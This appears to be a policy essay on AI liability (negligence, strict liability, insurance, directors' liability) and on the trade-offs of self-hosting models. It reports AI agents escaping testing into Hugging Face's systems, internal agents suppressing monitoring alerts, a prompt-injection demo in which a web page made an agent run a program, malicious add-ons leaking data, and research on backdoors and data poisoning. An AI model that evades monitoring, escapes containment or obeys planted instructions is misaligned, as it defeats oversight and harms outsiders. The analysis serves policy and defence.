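Supporters of strict liability think that negligence law leaves too much harm uncompensated. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a negligence claim requires showing a precaution the developer should have taken. If no one yet knows how to predict or prevent a model's harmful behavior, no such precaution exists, and the victim bears the loss.

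Suppose releasing a model is worth $30 million to a developer but would cause $50 million of expected harm to outsiders, even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million on average, so it would hold the model back. If negligence concerned only precautions, a developer that took them would owe nothing and would release the model.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Similarly, a judge in an English case about cricket said that if a ground is too dangerous to play on, the players should go elsewhere. This argument works well for a major release, where a jury can examine one decision, but less well for the amount of testing a developer does. If a thousand test runs each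 carry a small risk to outsiders, a jury will struggle to say at which run the developer should have stopped.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm a model causes but does not credit the developer with all the good. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $1 million, saves users $10 million by preventing illness, and leads to $4 million of harm when some people misuse the answers. Answering leaves society $7 million better off, but under strict liability the developer loses $3 million, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if answering was reasonable.

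Weil and others propose subsidies for beneficial AI to solve this. But a developer would keep a general subsidy whether or not its model answered, so it would still do better by refusing. To change that, the government would have to reward the right answers to particular kinds of question, which, as Ramakrishnan observes, would take a great deal of expertise.

The objection is much weaker in a case like Hugging Face. The people whose systems the agents entered did not benefit, and strict liability for escapes would not make a released model less helpful. It could discourage testing, some of which protects the public by finding dangers early. But a developer could limit this effect by containing its tests better, which is what outsiders would want. So there is a reasonable case for strict liability when agents escape from testing, even if negligence is better for misuse of a released model.

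Some reformers would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to design a new pathogen surely would, but the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and it comes in degrees. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability is often worse than negligence at encouraging care when the harm would bankrupt the developer.

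The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill based on strict liability. Critics of such bills worry that if developers of open-weight models had to pay for every misuse, they might stop publishing weights, and independent safety researchers would lose models they can inspect from the inside. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot monitor the model's use, correct its behavior or cut off a criminal, and anyone can remove its protections. The AI researcher Andrew Ng would place liability on specific applications, not on the underlying model. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to excuse developers completely, and would have courts weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

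To make negligence fairer to victims, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take her case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. Courts might treat behavior as a malfunction if it would be a crime in a human, if it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or if the developer itself did not want it. An agent's break-in to a stranger's computers would easily count as a malfunction, so Hugging Face could reach a jury without OpenAI's internal records. A chatbot's plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not count. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

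A drawback of the inference is that claimants have less need to search a company's records for evidence of carelessness. What they find there can embarrass the company and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan thinks the loss would be small, because claimants have other reasons to look for wrongdoing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, claims that OpenAI rushed the model out over the objections of its own safety researchers.

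Ramakrishnan cites two US federal proposals. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under principles drawn from product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. That duty would do little for Hugging Face or the cyclist, since neither was using the model that caused the harm.

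### What developers choose to find out

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their own risks. This worry applies under any of these standards because, in the cost formula, an investigation reduces p, the chance of harm, but also creates records that can raise q, the chance that a victim wins.

Suppose a developer faces a 4% chance of causing a $10 million harm, and victims would win in court one time in four. Its expected liability is $100,000. A $20,000 investigation would cut the chance of harm to 2%, but the resulting documents would help victims win three times in four. Expected liability would rise to $150,000, and including the cost of the investigation, the developer would be $70,000 worse off. The developer therefore saves money by skipping a $20,000 investigation that would reduce expected harm by $200,000.

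California's suit against OpenAI offers some support for this worry. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Associated Press reports that California's attorney general used both disclosures against the company. But at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when it published the findings, so the fear of lawsuits does not stop all disclosure.

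The malfunction inference could help here, although Ramakrishnan proposes it for a different reason. If victims of an obvious malfunction won three-quarters of their cases whether or not the developer had investigated, the developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. Its expected liability would be $300,000 without the investigation and $150,000 with it, so the $20,000 investigation would be worthwhile. The European presumption for obvious malfunctions should have a similar effect. The presumption for failing to disclose evidence would help less, because a developer that never investigated has little to disclose.

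Ramakrishnan does not think changes to liability can fully solve the problem, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate their risks properly. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. However, developers can only report incidents they know about, and in July Hugging Face noticed an incident before the developer did.

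## When the harm is larger than the developer or its insurer can pay

A court can award a victim her whole loss, but she can collect only what the defendant and its insurers have. That is enough for most accidents, but it would not be for some of the disasters that AI might cause, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or a long failure of the power grid. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

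### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.3% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would lower that to 0.2%. The precaution would save society an expected $1 billion a year, twenty times its cost. But if the developer can pay at most $20 billion, the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $20 million a year. The developer therefore saves money by not taking the precaution, even if victims always sue and win.

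This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described in 1986. It also changes which risks the developer works on. Suppose another $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth $100 million to both the developer and society. The developer would pay for this precaution but not for the one against the trillion-dollar risk, although society would gain ten times as much from the second.

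There is good evidence that firms behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong findings from polluting industries, including the economist Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling. Requiring firms to carry insurance can improve their record.

### Can a trillion-dollar company be judgment-proof?

The $20 billion figure may seem low. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That is about $750 billion more than the whole catastrophe would cost.

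Victims could not collect nearly that much. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and it would collapse if the company's model had just caused a $1 trillion disaster. Customers might leave, governments might shut the service down, and engineers could leave for a rival, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Lenders with collateral would collect before the victims, who normally could not claim shareholders' other property. If the company kept a tenth of its value and a bankruptcy court gave all of it to the victims, they would receive $175 billion, or 17.5 cents for each dollar of harm.

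The shareholders, however, would have lost all $1.75 trillion. Reducing the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.75 billion a year to them, more than the precaution is worth to society. Trout calls this a survival motive and takes it from a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. Owners who stand to lose future profits as well as present assets may take more care than the judgment-proof problem predicts, and sometimes too much.

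But a company can also fail by falling behind. Suppose the precaution delays each new model by a month and raises the chance that a rival takes the whole market by one percentage point. That would cost the shareholders $17.5 billion on average, ten times what they gain from the lower risk of catastrophe. Evans and Gilpatric find that firms threatened mainly by poor profits take even less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts.

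Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts the largest developers' decisions more than their inability to pay does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, but it fits the arithmetic. Fear of losing a valuable company is a real incentive, but whether it makes developers more careful depends on whether an accident or a competitor seems the closer threat. The fear is also weaker if investors expect the government to rescue a company it considers vital to national security.

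Small developers have much less to lose. For the owners of a company worth $1 billion, the same reduction in risk is worth $1 million a year, so they would not take the precaution even if they had no competitors.

### When ruin is already certain

Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, making it larger costs the firm nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but earns more. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that choosing the safer release was reasonable care, and the developer would then owe nothing.

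Another example from Ramakrishnan tests this argument more closely. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among safety programs that reduce the chance of a $200 billion harm. The last two columns show the cost of each program plus the expected losses.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of harm | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
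| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, which is the worst for society. If a court applying negligence would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, so it upgrades. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive program, compliance costs $200 million, and staying with the basic program is cheaper at $60 million. Negligence can therefore lead to more care than strict liability, but it cannot make a firm spend more on safety than it would otherwise expect to lose. A court that required the ideal level of care from this developer would get less care than one that required only the advanced program.

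Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to give a company's own lawyers more influence. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that thorough testing may save the company after a disaster, which would not be true under strict liability.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when their models cause smaller accidents. If a model did modest harm in a way that could have led to catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify if a court believed that a similar escape could have done far more damage.

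In principle, this solves the problem completely. Suppose that for every $1 trillion catastrophe there are 100 incidents with the same cause that do $5 million of damage each. The developer could pay $20 billion after the catastrophe, leaving $980 billion uncollectable. Spreading that over the 100 incidents adds $9.8 billion in punitive damages to each. The $50 million precaution prevents one catastrophe every thousand years on average, and therefore one incident every ten years. It now saves the developer $980 million a year in punitive damages as well as the original $20 million, for a total of $1 billion, which equals its value to society.

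A court would have to know how many incidents to expect for each catastrophe. If the true number were 1,000, the right addition would be $980 million instead of $9.8 billion, and nobody has the data to tell the two cases apart. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, and $9.8 billion is 1,960 times a loss of $5 million. Courts can consider the harm that might have happened, but justifying such a large ratio would stretch that principle a long way. Punitive damages also usually require recklessness or worse, so a merely careless developer would owe none unless the law changed.

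Even if courts accepted the idea, a developer that owed $9.8 billion for a $5 million accident would have a strong incentive to hide it. The developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely.

### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. State insurance guaranty associations work similarly. When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers help pay its customers' claims.

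Suppose five frontier developers can each pay $20 billion. The precaution would then reduce their combined expected liability by $100 million. The developer that needs the precaution would still gain only $20 million from it, but the other four would gain $80 million, so they could pay the whole $50 million and still save $30 million. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on standards, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

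A developer might take more risks because its rivals would bear some of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer responsible for the harm pay everything it has first. But bankruptcy could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery or put its technology in worse hands, so Friedman also considers help before that point, perhaps as a loan that the company must repay.

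Friedman's suggested formula for dividing the bill seems weaker. It is based on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and revenue from AI, which measure a developer's size much better than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also counted testing.

Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent for shared liability. In 1975, Congress made all US nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with payment due after the accident. Trout notes that the operators did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers also compete more directly than power plants and guard their methods closely, so a rival might not know that a precaution was missing. Five companies with $20 billion each could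 cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion harm, or less if the disaster destroyed confidence in the whole industry.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make a firm less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this effect. An insurer can charge careful firms less, require each firm to pay part of any loss, inspect its operations, or refuse cover until it meets certain conditions. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants against claims by outsiders, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and their findings affect the premiums.

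A firm has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay, so the law would have to require the insurance. If it required $20 billion of cover, which Trout estimates is about the most any company can buy, the $50 million precaution would save the insurer an average of $20 million a year. The insurer might pass all of this on to the developer through a lower premium. The developer would also save an average of $20 million a year on its own $20 billion at risk, but it would still decline the precaution, because the two savings total only $40 million.

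Insurers may charge more than the expected loss, however, because they dislike uncertainty. This could lead a developer to take more care than it would if premiums matched the expected loss. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they would want 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the insurer lowered its rate from 8% to 5% because of the precaution, the developer would save $60 million a year and would buy the precaution.

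Trout proposes requiring the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of insurance, for catastrophes only. The policies could not contain the usual exclusions, such as failures of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Ideally, the developers would jointly own the insurer, which could then pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a stake in the subject. But the policies AI insurers sell now look more like the alternative Trout criticizes, which is modest cover for many companies.

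Insurers can also fail as regulators. They save money whenever a client avoids liability, whether or not anyone is safer, and Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. Competing insurers may set prices too low and correct them only after claims come in, which doesn't work for a disaster that might happen only once. Insurers did not foresee the September 11 attacks or the business losses from pandemic lockdowns. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance when the accident happened.

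Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a related conclusion about professional firms that use AI. A radiology practice might promise to pay for errors its staff miss, to show clients that its staff can still read scans without AI. But a practice whose staff have lost that skill can make the same promise if an insurer will cover the payments.

In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which the promise distinguishes good practices from bad ones depends on this sum, leaving out the insurer's markup:

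W + qK

Here W is the practice's own capital, K is the insurer's, and q is the chance that an audit by the insurer reveals the staff's skill. If the practice has $1 million and its insurer has $10 million but never audits, the sum W + qK is $1 million. If audits reveal the staff's skill half the time, it is $6 million. Real clients can learn about a practice in other ways, but the model is a good reason not to treat a large policy as evidence of skill.

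### Exclusions and the policies now on sale

Many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risk. Most US businesses carry commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which covers claims for injury and property damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for these policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By September, insurers had added them to thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

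Exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and most clients have not checked whether their policy has one (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, so claims under them may end in dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor, so a policy that doesn't mention AI may be worth more than one that does.

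Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot how much weight a balcony can bear, an engineer glances at the answer, and the balcony falls on a passerby. The insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI, and the contractor could blame the engineer. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

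If the insurer wins, its exclusions leave the passerby to rely on the contractor's own money, even after an ordinary accident. A contractor with $200,000 can pay only a tenth of a $2 million injury, and the chatbot provider's terms would probably prevent the contractor from recovering the rest from the provider.

Companies can buy separate AI policies from startups such as Armilla and Testudo and from established insurers such as Munich Re. According to Bauer, policies that expressly cover AI liability now have limits "in the eight figures" (at least $10 million but less than $100 million) for each organization. That would easily pay for the balcony, but would cover less than a ten-thousandth of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

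### Personal liability for directors

Directors could never pay for a catastrophe either, but the threat of personal ruin might still change their decisions. A director with a fortune of $100 million who owns 0.1% of the developer would bear $50,000 of the $50 million precaution. If a catastrophe would cost her everything, reducing its chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100,000 to her, so she would vote for the precaution. Florida's suit against OpenAI already seeks to hold Altman personally liable, though US law generally holds executives liable to outsiders only for wrongs they took part in.

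Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, which would remove most of this incentive. Research that Trout cites found that the insurers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct, so they do not reliably replace the incentive. A law could ban such insurance for AI catastrophes, but cautious people might then refuse to serve as directors, leaving the decisions to people who think the danger is imaginary.

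### Harms that no payment can address

No payment could compensate for human extinction, and nobody would be left to sue. The same is true in practice of a permanent loss of control over AI systems, because it could remove the courts and governments that enforce judgments. In smaller disasters, money cannot compensate the dead either, but their families can collect it, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to prevent the deaths.

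Liability can reduce the worst risks only if they share causes with smaller harms. A developer that pays $10 million each time an agent escapes from testing has a reason to improve its containment, and better containment might also prevent an irreversible escape. Trout expects efforts to prevent lesser catastrophes to help in this way. But a model might behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop. Liability could not reduce that risk, because there would be no earlier incident to sue over.

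The government could instead charge developers for the risk before any harm occurs, as Trout has proposed for disasters too large for commercial insurance. In the first example, the precaution would lower the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.3% to 0.2%, cutting the developer's charge from $3 billion to $2 billion a year, so the developer would spend $50 million on it. The charge would work like a tax and would not depend on anyone surviving to claim the money. But officials would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the charge ten times too high or too low.

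## What running the model yourself secures and what it gives up

A court judgment helps a victim only if someone else is responsible for the harm and can pay for it. Self-hosting instead prevents some failures by removing the outside party that could have caused them. How many it prevents depends on who owns the computers and who holds the weights.

### Three degrees of control

The most limited form of self-hosting is a private instance, in which a cloud company reserves computing capacity for one customer and runs a model there. The clinic would decide which of its staff could use the model. But the cloud company's machines would still process every record, and the company could replace the model or close the account if the contract allowed it. The model may also be closed, in which case the clinic could not take a copy with it when it left.

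The clinic could instead download a model with open weights and run it on a rented server. The clinic then chooses the model, which stays the same until the clinic installs a new version. The server's owner could still copy the clinic's data or switch the server off, although the clinic could load the same weights on another company's server within days. Some chips can hide the data even from the server's owner and produce a signed record of the software they have loaded.

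If the clinic owns the hardware as well, no outside company needs access to anything.

| Arrangement | Who else could see the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private instance in a cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company or the developer | The cloud company |
| Open weights on a rented server | The server's owner | The clinic | The clinic or the server's owner |
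| Open weights on an owned server | Nobody, unless someone breaks in or the software leaks | The clinic | The clinic |

Many people who use open-weight models rent access to them, as they would to a closed model, instead of running them themselves. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on December 1, 2026, and also sells access to it through its Bedrock service. Amazon says Bedrock does not store customers' data or train on it, but *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Bedrock can send a Frankfurt customer's requests to data centers anywhere in the world, because Amazon does not yet offer to process them only within the EU. A clinic that had to keep its records in Europe could not use Ergo through Bedrock.

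### Which failures go away

A clinic that loads its own model knows which file it loaded, so no host can quietly substitute a cheaper one. But the clinic still has to download the right file, and Cornelißen reports that altered copies of Ergo, with the safeguards removed, already circulate on Hugging Face. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a third party are less certain what they are getting. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by ModelIndex.ai, lists nine providers of Ergo, but they do not all offer the same service. One accepts only a quarter as much text at a time as the others listed beside it.

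Running the model on its own server makes a clinic's records much less likely to be exposed, because no host's engineer can read them and no court can order a host to hand them over. Mistakes in the clinic's own setup can still expose them. In *Building a Privacy-First AI Lab* (2025), William Zujkowski says he ran models at home for six months believing the system was completely private. A check of the network traffic then showed that every device in the house, including smart appliances, could reach the model. Nobody seems to have exploited this, but the same setting in a clinic could open the model to anyone on the waiting-room Wi-Fi.

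Self-hosting also protects users when a provider changes or withdraws a model. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, closed its K2 series to new users on October 31, 2026 and will retire it by the end of December, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Customers who built products on Moonshot's service have to switch to another model or provider, but anyone who downloaded K2's weights can keep running it for as long as their hardware lasts. Open weights also help customers who rent, because another provider may keep selling the old model. But if a self-hosting clinic's only server breaks, the clinic has no service until the spare part arrives.

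Self-hosting does not by itself prevent serious errors. A model that turns 5 milligrams into 50 on Amazon's computers will do the same on the clinic's. But self-hosting does make testing more valuable. Suppose the clinic pays $20,000 to have doctors check 2,000 summaries against the original records. If a provider replaces the model every three months, the clinic must spend $80,000 a year to keep its results current. A clinic that owns the weights pays once, and the results stay valid until it decides to upgrade.

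### Vitalik Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has tested how far one person can take self-hosting. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes the resulting setup in detail, with a warning not to copy it and assume it is secure.

Buterin mostly uses Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. It writes 90 tokens (word fragments) a second on a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip, 51 on a laptop with an AMD chip, and 60 on the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia. A larger version with 122 billion parameters does not fit on the Nvidia laptop and runs at 18 to 22 tokens a second on the other two machines. Buterin finds anything below 50 too slow to be worth using. A 500-token letter takes under six seconds at 90 tokens a second and nearly half a minute at 18.

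The model usually works inside a sandbox, where a program can open only the files in one folder and any others that Buterin has allowed. A separate program lets the model read his email and Signal messages and write to him, but it sends messages to anyone else only after he approves them. He suggests letting the model spend up to $100 a day in cryptocurrency without approval.

These precautions are necessary because a local model still reads text from strangers, and it may follow instructions hidden in that text. Buterin cites a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer using OpenClaw, a popular program that turns a language model into an agent. The researchers asked it to summarize some web pages, and one page got it to download and run a program.

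Malicious add-ons can also send a user's data elsewhere, even when the model runs at home. Security researchers whom Buterin quotes found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the OpenClaw add-ons they had seen, including one that silently sent the user's data to its author's server. If that rate applied to every add-on, someone who installed five at random would have a 56% chance of installing at least one malicious one (1 − 0.85⁵). The rate may be lower among popular add-ons.

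Buterin hopes that the person and the model will catch each other's mistakes. When he tested the system with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. If each missed one scam in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. That estimate is optimistic for someone who approves fifty messages a day and no longer reads them closely.

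Running the model yourself does not remove its errors. The model once gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers; the correct answer is 2,768. After it repeatedly failed at a difficult cryptographic programming problem, Buterin gave the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. He considers laptop models good enough for limited tasks such as transcription, translation and summarizing, and would send harder questions to a remote model after a local one had removed the private details. A clinic could do this too, although a patient with a rare disease in a small town may be identifiable even after her name is removed.

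### The price in ability

The best open-weight models are much stronger than the one on Buterin's laptop. The table compares three of them with leading closed models. Amazon (2026) published the scores and ran most of the tests, but took the AutomationBench scores from an independent leaderboard. Mistral Large 4 is from the French company Mistral.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
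|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test of very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

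How much ability a self-hoster gives up depends heavily on the task. On professional work and ordinary programming, the best open model roughly matches the best closed ones. On scientific computing it scores about half as high, and on very long tasks less than a third as high. Amazon has a stake in how the open models compare. Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests, but Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the nine public ones.

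Independent measurements also put Kimi close to the frontier. In October, it scored 55 on an index of ten tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Another measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at a little over four months and estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those open models can handle.

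None of this applies to a laptop, because a person who wants to be only three to six months behind needs data-center hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is 58 times the graphics memory of Buterin's Nvidia machine. Ergo's smallest official version is 626 gigabytes.

Even a small loss of ability can matter a lot if the task is important. Suppose the clinic writes 72,000 letters a year, and the closed model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 letter per 1,000 and the open model in 1.5. With the open model, the clinic's doctors would have 108 dangerous letters to catch each year instead of 72. But for some narrow jobs, a small model is enough. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without needing a signal, because the whole model fits on the phone.

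### The price in money

A customer who rents pays for each unit of use, whereas an owner pays a large fixed sum and then a little for each unit. Let N be the yearly volume, a the price per unit bought, b the running cost per unit on owned hardware, and F the yearly fixed cost of owning. Renting costs aN, and owning costs F + bN. The two are equal when

aN = F + bN

and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

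N = F / (a − b)

Above this volume, owning is cheaper. If b is at least as large as a, owning is never cheaper, because the owner saves nothing per unit to offset the cost of the hardware.

A server that can run Ergo has eight advanced Nvidia chips and sells for $400,000 to $500,000, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Suppose the server costs $450,000 and lasts three years, and a part-time engineer costs another $50,000 a year. F is then $200,000 a year. Suppose also that b, the cost of electricity and cooling, is $0.50 per million tokens.

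Providers charge different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Bedrock charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes, an average of $1.50 per million if the model reads three tokens for each one it writes. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half as much as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, according to Willison.

| What the customer would otherwise rent | a, per million tokens | Break-even volume per year |
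|---|---|---|
| Ergo on Bedrock | $1.50 | 200 billion tokens |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $4.00 | 57 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.00 | 27 billion tokens |

If each of the clinic's 72,000 letters takes 10,000 tokens, including the record the model reads, the clinic uses 720 million tokens a year. That is less than a thirtieth of the lowest break-even volume in the table. The clinic would pay $5,760 a year for Opus 5.5 or about $200,000 for its own server. If a leak of its records would cost $3 million, the server is worth the extra money only if it cuts the yearly chance of a leak by about 6.5 percentage points, and few reputable hosts can have a risk that high.

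Large companies may not break even either. To process 200 billion tokens in a year, a server has to average 6,300 a second around the clock, and most offices use little at night. Renting the server by the hour avoids the fixed cost but raises b. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice the Bedrock price. At that ratio, b would be about $3, so self-hosting Ergo would never be cheaper than Bedrock, though it could still be cheaper than Opus 5.5.

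Self-hosting a small model would cost less. If a good enough laptop costs the clinic $2,000 a year and the running cost is the same, the clinic would spend $2,360 a year in total, less than half what it would pay for Opus 5.5. That is still more than the $1,080 that Ergo costs on Bedrock, and a monthly technician visit at $500 would cancel the saving over Opus 5.5.

Most buyers of large servers are therefore paying for control. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses used open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work.

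### Owning the weights is not understanding them

The weights of a large model are a trillion or more numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do in every situation. The training data would give some clues, but developers rarely release it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. Full disclosure is possible, since a Swiss public consortium published its model's data and training code along with the weights.

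A model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. A backdoored model might summarize medical records accurately but leave out the patient's allergies whenever a record contains a certain phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If it were eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and a million tests would cover less than 0.001% of them.

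Even extensive testing can miss a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans with and without a tumor. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by looking at its answers. Finding even one input on which the altered and honest versions differ would be at least as hard as forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe would take impossibly long.

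An inspector who has the weights might still notice the added machinery. But for certain simple kinds of network, the paper proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with both the weights and the training data, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. Publishing the weights therefore cannot guarantee that a model is clean, though the proof does not cover large language models, so inspecting Ergo's weights may still be useful. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and other colleagues later found ways to remove some backdoors without detecting them, but only for certain mathematically simple tasks.

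A model can contain a backdoor even if its developer is honest. Language models learn from text that strangers put on the internet, and an attacker can plant some of it, which researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. That number was enough even for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters and had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment left open whether more harmful behavior would be as easy to plant in a model as large as Ergo.

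*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, another 2025 paper, is closer to the clinic's problem. Alber and colleagues replaced one training token in 100,000 with medical misinformation. The poisoned models made harmful medical errors more often but scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so a clinic could not have told from those scores that a model was poisoned.

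Rented models can contain backdoors too, but a self-hoster may also download a copy that someone else has altered, and it will not automatically receive a fix if the developer discovers a problem. A self-hoster is better protected against a backdoor meant to steal data, because a model in a sandbox with no internet connection cannot send the records anywhere. However, the sandbox would not stop a backdoor that makes the model omit a patient's allergy.

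### Patches and misuse

A provider's engineers repair security flaws in the software around the model, often before customers hear of them. A self-hoster has to make these repairs itself. If the clinic's technician visits once a month, repairs are delayed by about 15 days on average, during which attackers may know about the flaw.

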